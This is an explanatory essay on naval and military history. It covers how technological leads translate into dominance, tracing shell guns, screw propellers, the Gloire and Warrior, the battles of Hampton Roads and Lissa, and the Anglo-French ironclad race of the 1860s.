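# Technological leads and military dominance: ironclads, dreadnoughts and colonial conquest

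## What counts as a technological lead, and what counts as dominance?

A technological lead in war is the gap between what one side's weapons can do and what its rival's can. Between about 1500 and 1914 European states held such leads several times, with very different results. In August 1860 the French navy completed *Gloire*, the first seagoing armoured warship. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Gloire (Battleship, 1860-1879)* (2001), she seemed to make every unarmoured battleship obsolete, but newer ships soon outclassed her and her wooden hull decayed quickly. France gained nothing lasting from her. In Peru, by contrast, 168 Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa from among several thousand attendants at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532, and Spain went on to govern Peru until the 1820s.

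In both years one side had weapons the other could not match, so having a lead does not explain the difference. Comparing such cases requires separate scales for the size of the lead and for what its holder gained.

### How to measure a lead

*Winning Without Technological Advantage* (Tollast and Watling, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, defines technological advantage in two ways. A force has it if its equipment does the same job more efficiently than the enemy's or gives it options that the enemy lacks. The first kind is a ratio between the two sides' performance, such as their shots per minute or range, and the second is a list of things only one side can do.

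A lead can also be measured by the number of years until a rival fields an equivalent weapon. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when each state adopted 29 weapons, from muskets to armed drones. Its "adoption lag" is the time between a weapon's first adoption anywhere and its adoption by a given state. In 1898, the French army adopted a field gun with a recoil mechanism, which kept the carriage steady between shots. Germany followed in 1904, a lag of six years.

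A single weapon can give its owner a lead on all of these measures. Infantrymen in the early nineteenth century carried muzzle-loaders, and normally had to stand to push powder and bullet down the barrel from the front. Breech-loaders open at the rear, so soldiers could reload them lying down, out of much of the enemy's fire. According to Hariri and Wingender, breech-loading rifles also fired three to five times as fast as the muzzle-loaders of their day. Prussia introduced such a rifle in the 1840s. Apart from a few Prussian allies, other states held back until Prussia had beaten Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870 only a few states lacked one. Prussia's lead lasted some twenty years before these victories convinced other states to adopt the weapon, and about four years afterwards.

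Dates of adoption ignore quantity. Hariri and Wingender record whether a state used a weapon, not how many it owned. They argue that armies re-equip quickly once they begin, as Russia did when it produced two million of its new magazine rifles within five years of adopting them in 1891. This argument is weaker for battleships, which are few, costly and slow to build. The length of a naval lead depends heavily on whether it is measured to the rival's first equivalent ship or its tenth. A lead in years also matters little if no war, or serious threat of one, occurs during it.

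Performance figures can mislead too. Tollast and Watling discuss the German MG42 machine gun of the Second World War, which fired 25 rounds a second. The researcher Richard Fisher judged it only marginally better than the slower British Bren, because its crew could not keep up that rate without constantly changing barrels. Allied soldiers who had faced the gun overwhelmingly testified otherwise, and Tollast and Watling side with them. Comparing weapons one by one can also identify the wrong side as the leader, because a lead can come from how well weapons work together. In 1940 much French equipment equalled or surpassed its German counterpart, but German mobile radios let tanks, aircraft and artillery work together faster than French commanders could respond.

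Overmatch is at the far end of the scale, a gap so wide that one weapon will almost certainly beat the other in a direct fight, whatever the skill of the users. Tollast and Watling illustrate it with modern fighters. An American F-16V with suitable missiles should beat a Russian Su-35S if all else is equal, but good Su-35S pilots with a sound plan could still stop an F-16 force from doing its job. The same pilots would struggle even to detect the stealthy F-22, and a mediocre F-22 pilot would probably beat a better pilot in an Su-35S.

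Overmatch compares opposing weapons rather than whole countries. Russian fighters overmatched Ukrainian fighters in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. Ukraine's ground-based missiles were also inferior to Russia's, but they could still track and hit Russian aircraft, and Ukraine used them to close its airspace. Tollast and Watling think an edge often has to pass a threshold before it brings any real benefit.

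### The levels of dominance

Dominance is the ability to impose one's will on rivals. It has three levels: winning battles, winning a war, and keeping control afterwards. Military theorists divide these levels slightly differently. Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*, distinguishes tactical, operational and strategic victory, which correspond roughly to the battle, the campaign and the political outcome of the war. He argues that success at the lower levels may help bring about strategic victory but is not enough to achieve it, and that no sensible person would call a victory strategic if the winner could sustain it for only weeks or months.

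The Zulu kingdom reached the first level without the second. At Isandlwana in January 1879, by Tollast and Watling's figures, 15,000 Zulu soldiers with spears defeated a British force of over 1,800 that had artillery and Martini-Henry breech-loading rifles. Britain won the war within the year. Better-armed powers have also won battles but lost the war. Bartholomees recounts that after the Vietnam War an American colonel, Harry Summers, remarked that the United States had won all the battles, and a North Vietnamese officer replied that this might be so but was "also irrelevant."

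Winning a war also does not guarantee keeping control. Britain, France and the United States looked like clear victors in 1918, but Bartholomees notes that their victory is now usually seen as a military success that left the underlying disputes unsettled and made some worse. Even Cajamarca did not give Spain control at once. An Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cusco four years later, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

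Bartholomees goes further and treats victory in war as an assessment rather than a fact. Saddam Hussein could claim to have won the Gulf War of 1991 because his regime survived it. That is a fair point about politics, but it makes "victory" an awkward term for comparing cases four centuries apart. Control is easier to check, because one can ask who governed a territory, who collected its revenue or whose ships could use a stretch of sea, and for how many years. Control also comes in degrees. Gray (2002), in *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory*, advises against treating decisive victory as all or nothing, because a more modest "strategic advantage" may serve a state's purposes well enough.

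Hariri and Wingender studied the middle level, winning wars, using 103 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. They ranked the two sides in each war by how many of the 29 weapons each had adopted. States that started a war with more advanced arms than their opponent won 89 per cent of the time, and those that started one with less advanced arms won 50 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Part of this gap comes from other strengths that well-armed states tend to have. Controlling for material capabilities such as population, industry and military spending shrinks it from 39 percentage points to 29.

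The association is still large, but Hariri and Wingender leave open whether it is causal, and states choose which wars to start. A ranking also shows which side was ahead but not by how much. The data exclude naval weapons and, because they cover only wars between recognised states, most colonial campaigns. They support the view that better arms usually help, but they cannot show how large a lead a small force needs against a large one.

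### Ships and guns

Until about 1860 the main fleets consisted of ships of the line, large wooden warships with rows of guns along both sides. They fought in single file, which let each ship turn its broadside, the guns along one side, towards the enemy. A volley fired by those guns together is also called a broadside.

Captains relied on volume of fire because aim was poor. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011), a history of naval innovation between 1840 and 1890, describes trials by the highly trained gun crew of HMS *Excellent*, the Royal Navy's gunnery school ship. Under a clear sky on a smooth sea, they hit a stationary target 3,000 yards away with about one projectile in ten. A ship with a few long-range guns therefore had little chance against one with many guns at close quarters.

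Most of those guns fired solid shot, iron balls that did their damage by impact. A shell is hollow and carries an explosive charge, which makes it much more dangerous to a timber hull. Armies had used shells for centuries, but navies, Breemer explains, had mostly kept them off their main warships because an accident could set fire to the ship carrying them. In the 1820s a French artillery officer, Henri-Joseph Paixhans, argued that shell guns would let small steamers destroy the largest ships of the line, and the French navy introduced the guns throughout its fleet in 1837. Paixhans expected the enemy to copy the guns, so he also wanted metal protection for the new ships.

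That protection is armour, at first wrought-iron plates fixed over the ship's side and later steel. Armour changed which projectiles were worth firing. A British officer who watched French trials in the 1850s, at a range of only twenty metres, reported that hollow shot turned to dust against the plates, solid shot broke up, and cast-steel shot split the plates but did not get through. For the rest of the century gunmakers looked for heavier and harder projectiles while shipbuilders looked for better plate, and this contest is the "race" of Breemer's title.

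Calibre, the inner diameter of a gun barrel, matters because the weight of projectiles of the same shape and material rises with the cube of their diameter. A 12-inch shell therefore weighs about eight times as much as a 6-inch one. Navies also adopted rifling, spiral grooves in the barrel that spin the projectile and improve its range and accuracy. A rifled gun may load from the muzzle or the breech.

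An ironclad is a steam warship with iron or steel armour, of the kind navies built from 1859 to the early 1890s. A pre-dreadnought is a battleship of the 1890s and early 1900s, typically with four heavy guns and many lighter ones. A dreadnought, named after HMS *Dreadnought* of 1906, has a main armament of many heavy guns of one calibre.

### The episodes, 1509 to 1914

| Date | Episode | Parties |
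|---|---|---|
| 1509 | Battle of Diu | Portugal; Mamluk Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut |
| 1510–1511 | Capture of Goa and Malacca | Portugal; Bijapur and the Malacca sultanate |
| 1519–1521 | Conquest of the Aztec empire | Spain and Indigenous allies; the Aztec empire |
| 1532–1572 | Conquest of the Inca empire | Spain and Andean allies; the Inca empire and its successor state |
| 1839–1842 | First Opium War | Britain; Qing China |
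| 1858–1860s | Ironclad building race | France; Britain |
| 1862 | Battle of Hampton Roads | United States; Confederate States |
| 1866 | Austro-Prussian War | Prussia and Italy; Austria and its German allies |
| 1866 | Battle of Lissa | Austria; Italy |
| 1870–1871 | Franco-Prussian War | France; Prussia and other German states |
| 1879 | Anglo-Zulu War | Britain; the Zulu kingdom |
| 1895–1896 | First Italo-Ethiopian War | Italy; Ethiopia |
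| 1896–1898 | Conquest of Mahdist Sudan | Britain and Egypt; the Mahdist state |
| 1906–1914 | Dreadnought building race | Britain; Germany |

### Comparable rivals and unequal ones

These episodes fall into two kinds. In some, both states could design and build the same sort of weapon, but one had it sooner. In others, one side had no realistic way to make the other's weapons during the war.

Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis at the US Air University, gives a reason to distinguish a lead from dominance. He argues that an advantage over a much weaker opponent is easier to gain and lasts longer than one over a near-equal. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. By contrast, Brow estimates that the American advantage in stealth aircraft lasted about twenty years. The United States had designed them to defeat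 Soviet air defences, but the Soviet Union collapsed and they flew instead against Iraq and Serbia, which could not develop a counter. Brow has only three cases, all from the twentieth century, and he concedes that nobody tested stealth against the Soviet Union. His explanation still applies to earlier periods, because the length of a lead depends mainly on whether the opponent has the skill and industry to match it.

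Among rivals of comparable strength, the first mover is the state that first puts a new kind of weapon into service, and the fast follower is the state that lets a rival innovate and then outbuilds it. Breemer writes that in the middle of the nineteenth century France was usually the innovator and Britain the "quick follower". Contests like theirs are the better test of how long a lead lasts and whether the leading state can use it in time, because the two sides had similar wealth, organisation and general knowledge.

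"Unequal" here refers to the ability to make or obtain equivalent weapons, not to size. Portugal was a small kingdom among larger Asian powers, and Atahualpa had tens of thousands of soldiers camped near Cajamarca. Brow compares states by an index that includes total population and the number of military personnel, and such an index would be of little use in either case. Some opponents fall between equal and unequal. States around the Indian Ocean already had cannon when the Portuguese arrived, and Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europe before it fought Italy in 1896.

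Wars between very unequal sides can show how far better weapons make up for smaller numbers, which a naval race between Britain and France cannot show. But these wars are harder to interpret because weapons were seldom the only difference between the sides. In Peru, the Spaniards arrived at the end of an Inca civil war and soon had many Andean allies, so the scale of their success is a poor measure of what their steel, horses and guns could do alone.

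## How did armoured steamships replace wooden fleets?

The wooden battleship became obsolete only when the French designer Henri Dupuy de Lôme combined the screw propeller, the shell gun and iron armour in one seagoing warship. Navies had tested all three inventions by the middle of the 1840s, yet French and British yards were still building wooden ships of the line in 1858. Each invention alone either had a serious drawback or could be added to a wooden ship.

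### The screw propeller

Early steam warships had paddle wheels, which were poorly suited to battleships. The wheels and much of the machinery stood above the waterline, where a single shell could disable them, and they took up space that a ship of the line needed for guns. According to Breemer, the engine, boilers and full load of coal of HMS *Gorgon*, a British paddle warship begun in 1835, made up about 40 per cent of her total weight, and some 60 feet of machinery separated her forward guns from those behind. Paddles also worked well only at a certain depth. They rose as the ship burned coal and grew lighter, and in rough seas each roll lifted one wheel out of the water.

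A screw propeller turns underwater at the stern, out of reach of most gunfire. It also lets the engine sit below the waterline and leaves the sides free for guns. John Ericsson, a Swedish engineer, and Francis Pettit Smith, an Englishman, each patented a design in 1836. Smith learned about the best shape partly by accident. Half the screw of his trial boat broke off against an obstacle, and the boat then went faster, according to *Battle of the paddles versus propellers*, an article from IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers.

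The Royal Navy launched its first screw warship, HMS *Rattler*, in April 1843 and tried many propellers on her. Reports from *The Times*, collected in pdavis.nl's *Rattler (1843)*, put her average speed in October 1844 at 9.9 knots (nautical miles per hour). *Prometheus*, a similar ship with paddles, had made 8¾ knots. That October, the Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, ordered six larger screw steamers.

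The famous contest between *Rattler* and the paddle sloop *Alecto* came afterwards, in the spring of 1845, when they raced along the North Sea coast. *Rattler* won by 23½ minutes over 80 miles in a calm, and by 40 minutes over about 60 miles into a head sea. On 3 April the crews tied the two ships stern to stern and steamed in opposite directions at full power. *Rattler* dragged *Alecto* backwards at 2.8 miles an hour, according to the caption of the Science Museum's 1845 print *HM Steam Sloops 'Rattler' and 'Alecto' Towing Stern to Stern*.

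IMarEST calls the tug-of-war "more of a PR exercise", and the earlier order for six ships supports that view. The comparison was also imperfect because *Rattler* was 12½ feet longer than *Alecto* and her hull moved through the water more easily. The races and the earlier speed trials are better evidence, and trials between two other sloops in 1849 gave similar results.

The screw propeller extended the useful life of the wooden battleship by letting navies put an engine into a ship of the line and keep her broadside. Britain did this with two existing ships in 1846, and in 1850 France launched *Napoléon*, the first battleship designed from the start to rely on steam. Dupuy de Lôme designed her with 90 guns and a speed of about 12 knots.

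Shipscribe's *Introduction*, Stephen Roberts's history of the French navy from 1816 to 1859, describes how the steam battleship *Napoléon* towed the French flagship up the Turkish straits against wind and current in October 1853, while the British fleet had to wait for better conditions. Sailing battleships were plainly out of date, but their replacements were wooden too. France eventually built ten wooden steam battleships and converted 28 sailing ships to steam, while Britain built 18 and converted 41.

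### The shell gun and Sinop

Paixhans, the artillery officer who promoted shell guns, had wanted a much more radical change. He first made his case for small ships with shell guns in *Nouvelle force maritime* (1821). A year later, *Nouvelle force maritime et application de cette force* proposed a completely new navy that would be cheaper and stronger than existing ones.

Ships had previously fired shells mostly from mortars, which lob them high into the air and are almost impossible to aim from a moving deck. Paixhans wanted to keep naval guns at their existing weight but bore them out to a larger calibre so they could fire shells on a nearly flat path. He planned to mount a few of them on fast steamers no larger than a frigate, the next size of warship below a ship of the line.

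As Breemer explains, Paixhans designed the scheme to offset Britain's much larger supply of experienced seamen. Ships of the line needed hundreds of them each, while the new steamers would need only 30 to 50, so France could match Britain without finding thousands more sailors.

The French navy tested the gun in January 1824 on an old 80-gun ship, *Pacificateur*. The shells tore large holes in her side, and the officers in charge realised that a hit at the waterline might have sunk her. They recommended the gun without reservation for coastal forts and gunboats, but only two to four for each ship of the line, and only after more tests. Shipscribe reports that their main fear was again the danger of storing many shells in a wooden ship. Later critics added that shell guns were less reliable than ordinary long guns and had a shorter effective range.

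These doubts slowed adoption. Breemer dates the fleet-wide introduction of shell guns to 1837, but most big ships received few of them at first. Shipscribe lists a standard armament of eight shell guns for a French 90-gun ship in 1838. In 1848 the same class was to carry 20 shell guns out of 86 guns in total.

The shell gun therefore became part of the ship of the line's armament instead of making the ship obsolete. Without armour, Paixhans's small steamers would have been just as vulnerable to shells, and a large ship could carry more shell guns. In 1822 a French naval lieutenant, Montgéry, had objected that both sides would adopt the weapon and then pay for protection against it, leaving neither better off. He cited American experiments in which five inches of iron stopped shells, slightly more than the thickness France eventually chose for *Gloire*'s armour.

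The best-known use of shell guns in battle came at Sinop, an Ottoman port on the Black Sea, on 30 November 1853. (Breemer misdates it to 1854.) A Russian squadron of six ships of the line, two frigates and three steamers attacked an Ottoman squadron of seven frigates, three corvettes and two steamers. The Ottomans lost about 3,000 men, possibly more, and every ship except *Taif*, a paddle frigate whose engine let her escape. The Russians lost no ships and had 37 men killed.

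Breemer calls Sinop the first vivid demonstration of how vulnerable wooden ships were to shellfire, but the battle was too one-sided to prove much about the shell gun alone. The Russians won with six wooden ships of the line, which would have been heavy favourites against anchored frigates even with solid shot. Only eight of the Russian flagship's 84 guns were shell guns. Red-hot solid shot, a much older weapon, could also set a wooden ship on fire, though shells may explain why the destruction was so complete.

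### Iron plate and Kinburn

Shipbuilders could use iron to build a hull or to armour one. In the 1840s the Royal Navy ordered several frigates with thin iron hulls and then fired at samples of the material. Gunners in Britain and France found that thin iron kept out shot no better than oak and threw off more dangerous splinters. Britain turned its iron frigates into troopships. Thick iron plates backed by timber performed much better, because the iron broke up the projectile and the wood caught most of the splinters.

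Thick plates are also very heavy, so an armoured ship had to give up speed or guns. Ships did not yet badly need the protection while navies expected to fight mainly with solid shot, which thick oak withstood reasonably well. In 1845 Dupuy de Lôme proposed a 28-gun steamer of 2,366 tons with a belt of layered iron about 6½ inches thick. The navy turned him down because it still doubted that iron could resist shellfire.

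The Crimean War of 1853 to 1856, in which France and Britain joined the Ottomans against Russia, changed this calculation. After Sinop, the French emperor Napoleon III argued that wooden ships could not safely attack Russian forts. He proposed floating batteries, which were slow, steam-driven gun platforms with iron sides. The allies were still building them when their ships of the line bombarded Sevastopol without success in October 1854. *Napoléon* had to withdraw after a shell opened a large leak in its side.

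Exactly a year later, three of the French batteries attacked the fort at Kinburn, on the northern shore of the Black Sea, alongside 13 ships of the line and many smaller vessels. Russian projectiles hit the batteries' four-inch wrought-iron armour many times but did no serious damage. Two men aboard the batteries died. About 45 Russians were killed, and the rest of the garrison, some 1,400 men, surrendered.

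Breemer credits the batteries' guns with silencing the fort, but Shipscribe notes that gunboats, mortar vessels and armed paddle steamers also did heavy damage. Kinburn is much stronger evidence for the value of armour than for the power of the batteries' guns. Four inches of iron kept out the fort's fire, whereas wooden ships had suffered badly under fire from forts a year before.

The batteries could not replace battleships. They made about four knots under their own power and needed a tow over long distances, so they could not catch an enemy fleet or keep up with their own. After Kinburn, a French naval commission met again to consider what the battle meant for its new building programme, but the final version of November 1857 still called for 40 fast battleships like the *Napoléon*.

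### *Gloire* and *Warrior*

Dupuy de Lôme and his engineers had put a clause into that programme which let the minister substitute ships of equal strength and cost. In March 1858, less than four months after the programme became law, the minister used the clause to order three armoured frigates, including *Gloire*, and to cancel two wooden battleships that the yards had not yet begun. By October the navy had decided that the new frigates were superior to ships of the line.

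*Gloire* was essentially a steam ship of the line with one gun deck instead of two and iron plates over her wooden sides. Armour, screw propulsion and explosive shells now made up for one another's weaknesses. Navies had hesitated to carry many shells mainly because enemy shells might set them off, and armour reduced that risk. The screw, unlike paddle wheels, left the sides clear for plates, and a powerful engine drove the heavier ship at about 13 knots. Explosive shells made armour worth its weight, because an armoured ship could set a wooden opponent alight while its own sides resisted return fire.

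Breemer considers the screw the key to this combination. It was necessary, but eight years passed between the launch of *Napoléon* and the order for *Gloire*. In that time the French navy saw shells damage its best wooden battleship at Sevastopol and iron armour resist them at Kinburn. Guns also improved. Rifled cannon could penetrate further than smoothbores, and according to Breemer the navy gave this as its reason for abandoning wooden warships.

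Britain replied with HMS *Warrior*. Her designers used the same three inventions but built a very different ship.

| | *Gloire* | *Warrior* |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | Wood | Iron |
| Displacement | About 5,600 tonnes | About 9,300 tonnes |
| Armour | 4.7 inches of iron over 17 inches of timber | 4.5 inches of iron over 18 inches of teak |
| Coverage | Bow to stern | Middle 213 feet, about 56 per cent of the length |
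| Guns when new | 36 rifled muzzle-loaders of 6.5 inches | 26 smoothbore 68-pounders, 10 rifled 110-pounders and 4 rifled 40-pounders |
| Speed under steam | About 13 knots | About 14 knots |
| Ordered | March 1858 | May 1859 |
| Launched | November 1859 | December 1860 |
| Completed | August 1860 | October 1861 |

Breemer rejects the usual explanation for *Gloire*'s wooden hull, that France could not get enough iron. France made 872,000 tonnes of pig iron in 1858, and an iron *Gloire* would have needed only about 2,000. He suggests that Dupuy de Lôme wanted to compare methods, since *Couronne*, ordered in the same group, had an iron hull. But pig iron is only the raw material, and national output does not show whether French works could deliver enough finished plates and frames on time, so a shortage remains possible.

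Building in iron saved weight compared with a timber hull of equal dimensions, which left more for engines, guns and armour. Iron also allowed *Warrior* to be very long, which made her faster. According to Breemer, the Admiralty left her ends unarmoured because it feared that plates there would make her unstable, a fear that proved unfounded. Her builders divided the ends into watertight compartments to limit flooding, but her steering gear lay outside the armour. Iron also had drawbacks, including faster growth of weed and shellfish on the bottom.

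The two navies also wanted the ships for different jobs. France meant *Gloire* to replace the ship of the line. The British Admiralty planned *Warrior* as a fast frigate that could choose the range and force an enemy to fight. The Admiralty was not sure she could withstand the massed guns of large wooden battleships at close quarters.

Dupuy de Lôme promised that one of his ironclads among wooden ships would be like a lion among sheep. The French firing trials against armour plate supported him. *Gloire* also handled well at sea. On a voyage from Algiers in September 1860, she was the only escort able to stay with the emperor's yacht in a storm. But neither *Gloire* nor *Warrior* ever fought a wooden battleship, so the claim that they outmatched wooden ships rested on trials.

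Navies acted on those trials without waiting for a battle. France ordered no more wooden battleships after March 1858. Breemer dates the halt to 1857, but the programme of that November still included them. French yards finished those already under construction and launched the last in 1861. Russia launched its last in 1860. Britain followed in 1861 and converted several unfinished wooden battleships into ironclads. Some ironclads were still built with wooden hulls for some years afterwards. By 1862 Britain and France each had 16 ironclads built or under construction, and Austria, Italy, Russia and Spain had also begun building them.

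### Hampton Roads

The main European navies had stopped building wooden battleships before the Battle of Hampton Roads, in the American Civil War, though popular accounts often credit that battle with ending the type. At Hampton Roads, an ironclad fought large wooden warships for the first time, and the next morning two ironclads fought each other for the first time.

The Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, could not build as many ships as the Union in the north, so its navy secretary, Stephen Mallory, looked for a few that would outclass the Union's. His engineers built an armoured gun house on the burned hull of a Union steam frigate, *Merrimack*. The ship, renamed *Virginia*, had four inches of iron over two feet of wood, ten guns and an iron ram at the bow.

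On 8 March 1862, *Virginia* attacked the Union ships blockading Norfolk. The Union had five large wooden warships in the anchorage. *Cumberland* and *Congress* were sailing ships at anchor, and the other three ran aground when they tried to join the fight. *Virginia* rammed *Cumberland*, which sank with 121 men and nearly pulled the ironclad down with her. *Congress* surrendered after an hour, and *Virginia* later set her on fire with red-hot shot. About 110 of *Congress*'s crew died.

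Return fire damaged *Virginia*'s funnel, two of her guns and some plates, but did not pierce her armour. Two of her crew were killed, while her opponents lost more than a hundred times as many. The ships she destroyed had no engines and little room to move, so the battle is weaker evidence of how a fleet of steam battleships would have done. It did confirm that the broadsides of wooden ships could not stop an ironclad at close range.

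Only darkness and a falling tide saved *Minnesota*, one of the stranded frigates. *Virginia* returned to attack her on 9 March and met the Union ironclad *Monitor*, which had arrived overnight. Ericsson, the screw propeller pioneer, had designed *Monitor* with a low hull and two 11-inch guns in a revolving turret protected by eight inches of iron. The two ships fought for about three hours, and neither pierced the other's armour. A shell burst against *Monitor*'s pilot house and temporarily blinded her captain. *Monitor* drew off for a while, and *Virginia*'s crew thought she was retreating and took their own ship back for repairs.

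The draw between *Monitor* and *Virginia* was partly due to poor preparation. *Virginia* carried only shells and hot shot for use against wooden ships, and none of the solid shot meant for armour. *Monitor*'s gunners used 15 pounds of powder per shot, but later tests showed that 30 pounds was safe, and that charge could pierce armour like *Virginia*'s. Armoured ships in 1862 were harder to sink than wooden ones but still vulnerable to naval guns already in service.

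*Virginia* was free to destroy the Union squadron for only one day, because the Union had started building its own ironclads the previous summer, after learning of the Confederate project. The blockade held, but *Virginia* kept Union ships out of the James River for two more months, until the Confederate army abandoned Norfolk. The ship floated too deep to escape upriver, so its crew burned it.

### Lissa

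Fleets of ironclads first met at sea on 20 July 1866, when Italy and Prussia were at war with Austria. An Italian fleet under Admiral Carlo di Persano was attacking Lissa, an Austrian island in the Adriatic, and an Austrian fleet under Rear Admiral Wilhelm von Tegetthoff came to relieve it. Italy had twelve ironclads to Austria's seven, and more of the modern rifled guns.

Tegetthoff could not rely on his guns to pierce armour at a distance, so he formed his ships into wedges, with the ironclads in front, and ordered them to close in and ram. Just before the fighting, Persano moved from his flagship, *Re d'Italia*, to another ironclad. The move opened a gap in his line, and captains who did not know he had moved kept looking to *Re d'Italia* for signals. His wooden squadron stayed out of the battle almost entirely.

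In the mêlée, Austrian fire disabled *Re d'Italia*'s steering. Tegetthoff's flagship, *Erzherzog Ferdinand Max*, then rammed the ship, which sank within minutes. A shell started a fire in the unarmoured stern of a smaller Italian ironclad, *Palestro*, which later blew up. Italy lost more than 600 men, while Austria lost 38 men and no ships.

Even a wooden battleship, the Austrian steam ship of the line *Kaiser*, survived after fighting several ironclads at close range and ramming one of them. Most of Austria's dead were in her crew, and she left the battle on fire, but she reached harbour. Her escape owed much to poor Italian gunnery, and no navy took it as a reason to build more ships like her.

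When both sides had armour, Italy's five extra ironclads and better guns counted for less than Austria's training and clear orders. Naval architects focused on the ramming of *Re d'Italia* and fitted battleships with rams for decades, although the ship had been nearly helpless when it was hit. The victory did little for Austria. Prussia had already beaten the Austrian army at Königgrätz on 3 July, and Italy gained Venetia in the peace despite losing at sea.

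## Why did France's head start in ironclads not win it command of the sea?

France completed its first seagoing ironclad, *Gloire*, in August 1860, fourteen months before Britain completed *Warrior* in October 1861. But command of the sea, the power to use it freely and to stop an enemy from doing so, takes a fleet, and France's lead looks longer when we compare the two countries' ironclad fleets instead of their first ships.

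The start and completion dates that *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* (Lambert 1998) gives for each large ironclad show that France had the larger ironclad fleet for most of the three and a half years to February 1864. France led for 14 months before Britain completed its first ironclad, and the two navies were then level at one ship each for the last ten weeks of 1861. France then moved ahead again, and the gap was widest in late August and early September 1862, when it had six in service and Britain had two. Britain drew level in February 1864, France led by one ship in 1865, and Britain took a lasting lead only in 1866.

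The totals below, except those marked †, come from Lambert's list, which stops at ships ordered in 1865 and omits the smallest ironclads. The marked figures come from StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870*, an online summary that cites no sources and should be used with some caution. It has two rows for 1858 and lists a British ironclad in commission in 1860, when *Warrior* was unfinished. It also lists 15 British ironclads in 1865 where Lambert has ten, probably because it includes small ones.

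| Year | Begun, France | Begun, Britain | In service at year's end, France | In service at year's end, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1858 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1859 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1860 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1861 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 1862 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 1863 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 1864 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 1865 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 1866 | 1† | 2† | 12 | 16 |
| 1867 | 0† | 5† | 16 | 19 |
| 1868 | 0† | 8† | 16 | 24 |
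| 1869 | 1† | 2† | 15† | 28† |
| 1870 | 2† | 6† | 16† | 34† |

### The French programme of 1860

*Gloire*'s trials convinced her designer, Dupuy de Lôme, that France could replace its entire wooden battle fleet. His promise of a lion among sheep was part of his case for funding. According to Breemer, he asked for ten more seagoing ironclads and eleven floating batteries within 18 months, which would have given France 16 seagoing ironclads by the summer of 1862. Lambert reports a larger eventual goal of forty ironclads and twenty batteries. The government ordered the ten ships on 16 November 1860 and opened a special credit of 100 million francs for them.

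French yards missed the deadline by years. The first of the ten, *Provence*, entered service in February 1865 and the last in October 1867. If all ten had arrived on time, France would have had 16 ironclads in the summer of 1862 against Britain's two.

Money was one reason for the delay. Until December 1861, Napoleon III's government raised supplementary funds without consulting the legislature. Lambert regards the end of this practice as the effective end of the naval race. If he is right, France stopped competing in earnest several months before its lead in finished ships peaked. The floating batteries of 1859 and 1860 had also used up enough money and materials for four battleships.

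### How Britain caught up

Britain's late start was partly a choice. Britain was ahead of France in wooden steam battleships, and a new type that made them obsolete would wipe out that lead. Sir Baldwin Walker, the Surveyor of the Navy, who was responsible for its ship designs, held that a country with so large a fleet should not introduce a costly new class of warship until a foreign power forced it to. Once that happened, a reply became "a matter not only of expediency, but of absolute necessity".

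Lambert thinks the Admiralty did follow this policy. By March 1858, the month France ordered *Gloire*, British designers had prepared a wooden-hulled ironclad frigate, but the Admiralty did not want to start another arms race. In Breemer's less flattering account, Walker first played down the French ships as an "experiment", expected them to be unstable in heavy seas and changed his mind only as reports from France accumulated. Some of the Admiralty's apparent patience was probably doubt about whether ironclads would work.

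Waiting was safe for Britain only because it could see what France was building. Napoleon III wanted the fleet to impress and made little effort to hide it. The Admiralty had detailed drawings of the new French ships, and in February 1861 the British naval attaché in Paris confirmed that France had ordered ten more.

Britain also had greater industrial resources. It made more than four times as much pig iron as France, and private firms on the Thames, Clyde and Mersey could build large iron hulls. But *Seagoing purposes indispensable to the defence of this country* (Fuller, 2003) shows from Admiralty records that these firms performed much worse than their reputation suggested. *Warrior*'s cost rose from an estimated £31.5 a ton to about £42. Builders and ironworks struggled to supply armour plates of the required quality. By September 1862 the frigate *Northumberland* was 14 months behind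 schedule, and the Admiralty's solicitor advised that the contract contained no penalty for slow progress. Walker's successor, Robert Spencer Robinson, concluded that "no reliance whatever" could be placed on private shipbuilders to meet their commitments.

The Royal Navy's own dockyards were quicker. In May and June 1861 the Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, ordered them to turn five unfinished wooden battleships into ironclads. Their timber was already seasoned, and most had engines. The first, *Royal Oak*, was ready in May 1863, nearly two years before *Provence*. Of the nine ironclads Britain ordered between April and September 1861, only three were in service by the end of 1864, all from royal dockyards. The three largest, built by private firms, were not finished until 1867 and 1868. Lambert attributes the late completion of one of them to the collapse of the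 French challenge, but *Northumberland*'s delays began well before that.

The half-built hulls of wooden battleships let Britain match the French programme without waiting for its own iron industry. Critics had attacked Somerset for continuing to build these ships after *Gloire*.

Paying for all this was the easier part. British naval spending rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861, but most of the increase went on crews and squadrons overseas. By Lambert's figures, Britain ordered about four ironclads a year for £1 million, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000, so the change added at most £400,000 a year, less than 4 per cent of the average naval budget. France, by contrast, was stretching its finances to build cheaper, wooden-hulled ironclads.

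### The invasion scare

British alarm about France began before *Gloire* was launched. Crossland (2019), in *Fearing for Merseyside*, traces the invasion scare of 1858 and 1859 to an attempt on Napoleon III's life by revolutionaries who included British citizens. People in Britain feared he would retaliate. The new French ships and the fortified base at Cherbourg, directly across the Channel, sustained this fear.

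Palmerston, who became prime minister again in 1859, used the fear of a French attack to win support for new forts around the naval dockyards, which were planned to cost £10–11 million. His chancellor, William Gladstone, thought the danger exaggerated, because France had not attacked during the Indian Mutiny of 1857, when much of the British army was busy, or after the attempt to assassinate Napoleon III in 1858. The radical politician Richard Cobden went further and accused Palmerston, in *The Three Panics* (1862), of deliberately spreading alarm.

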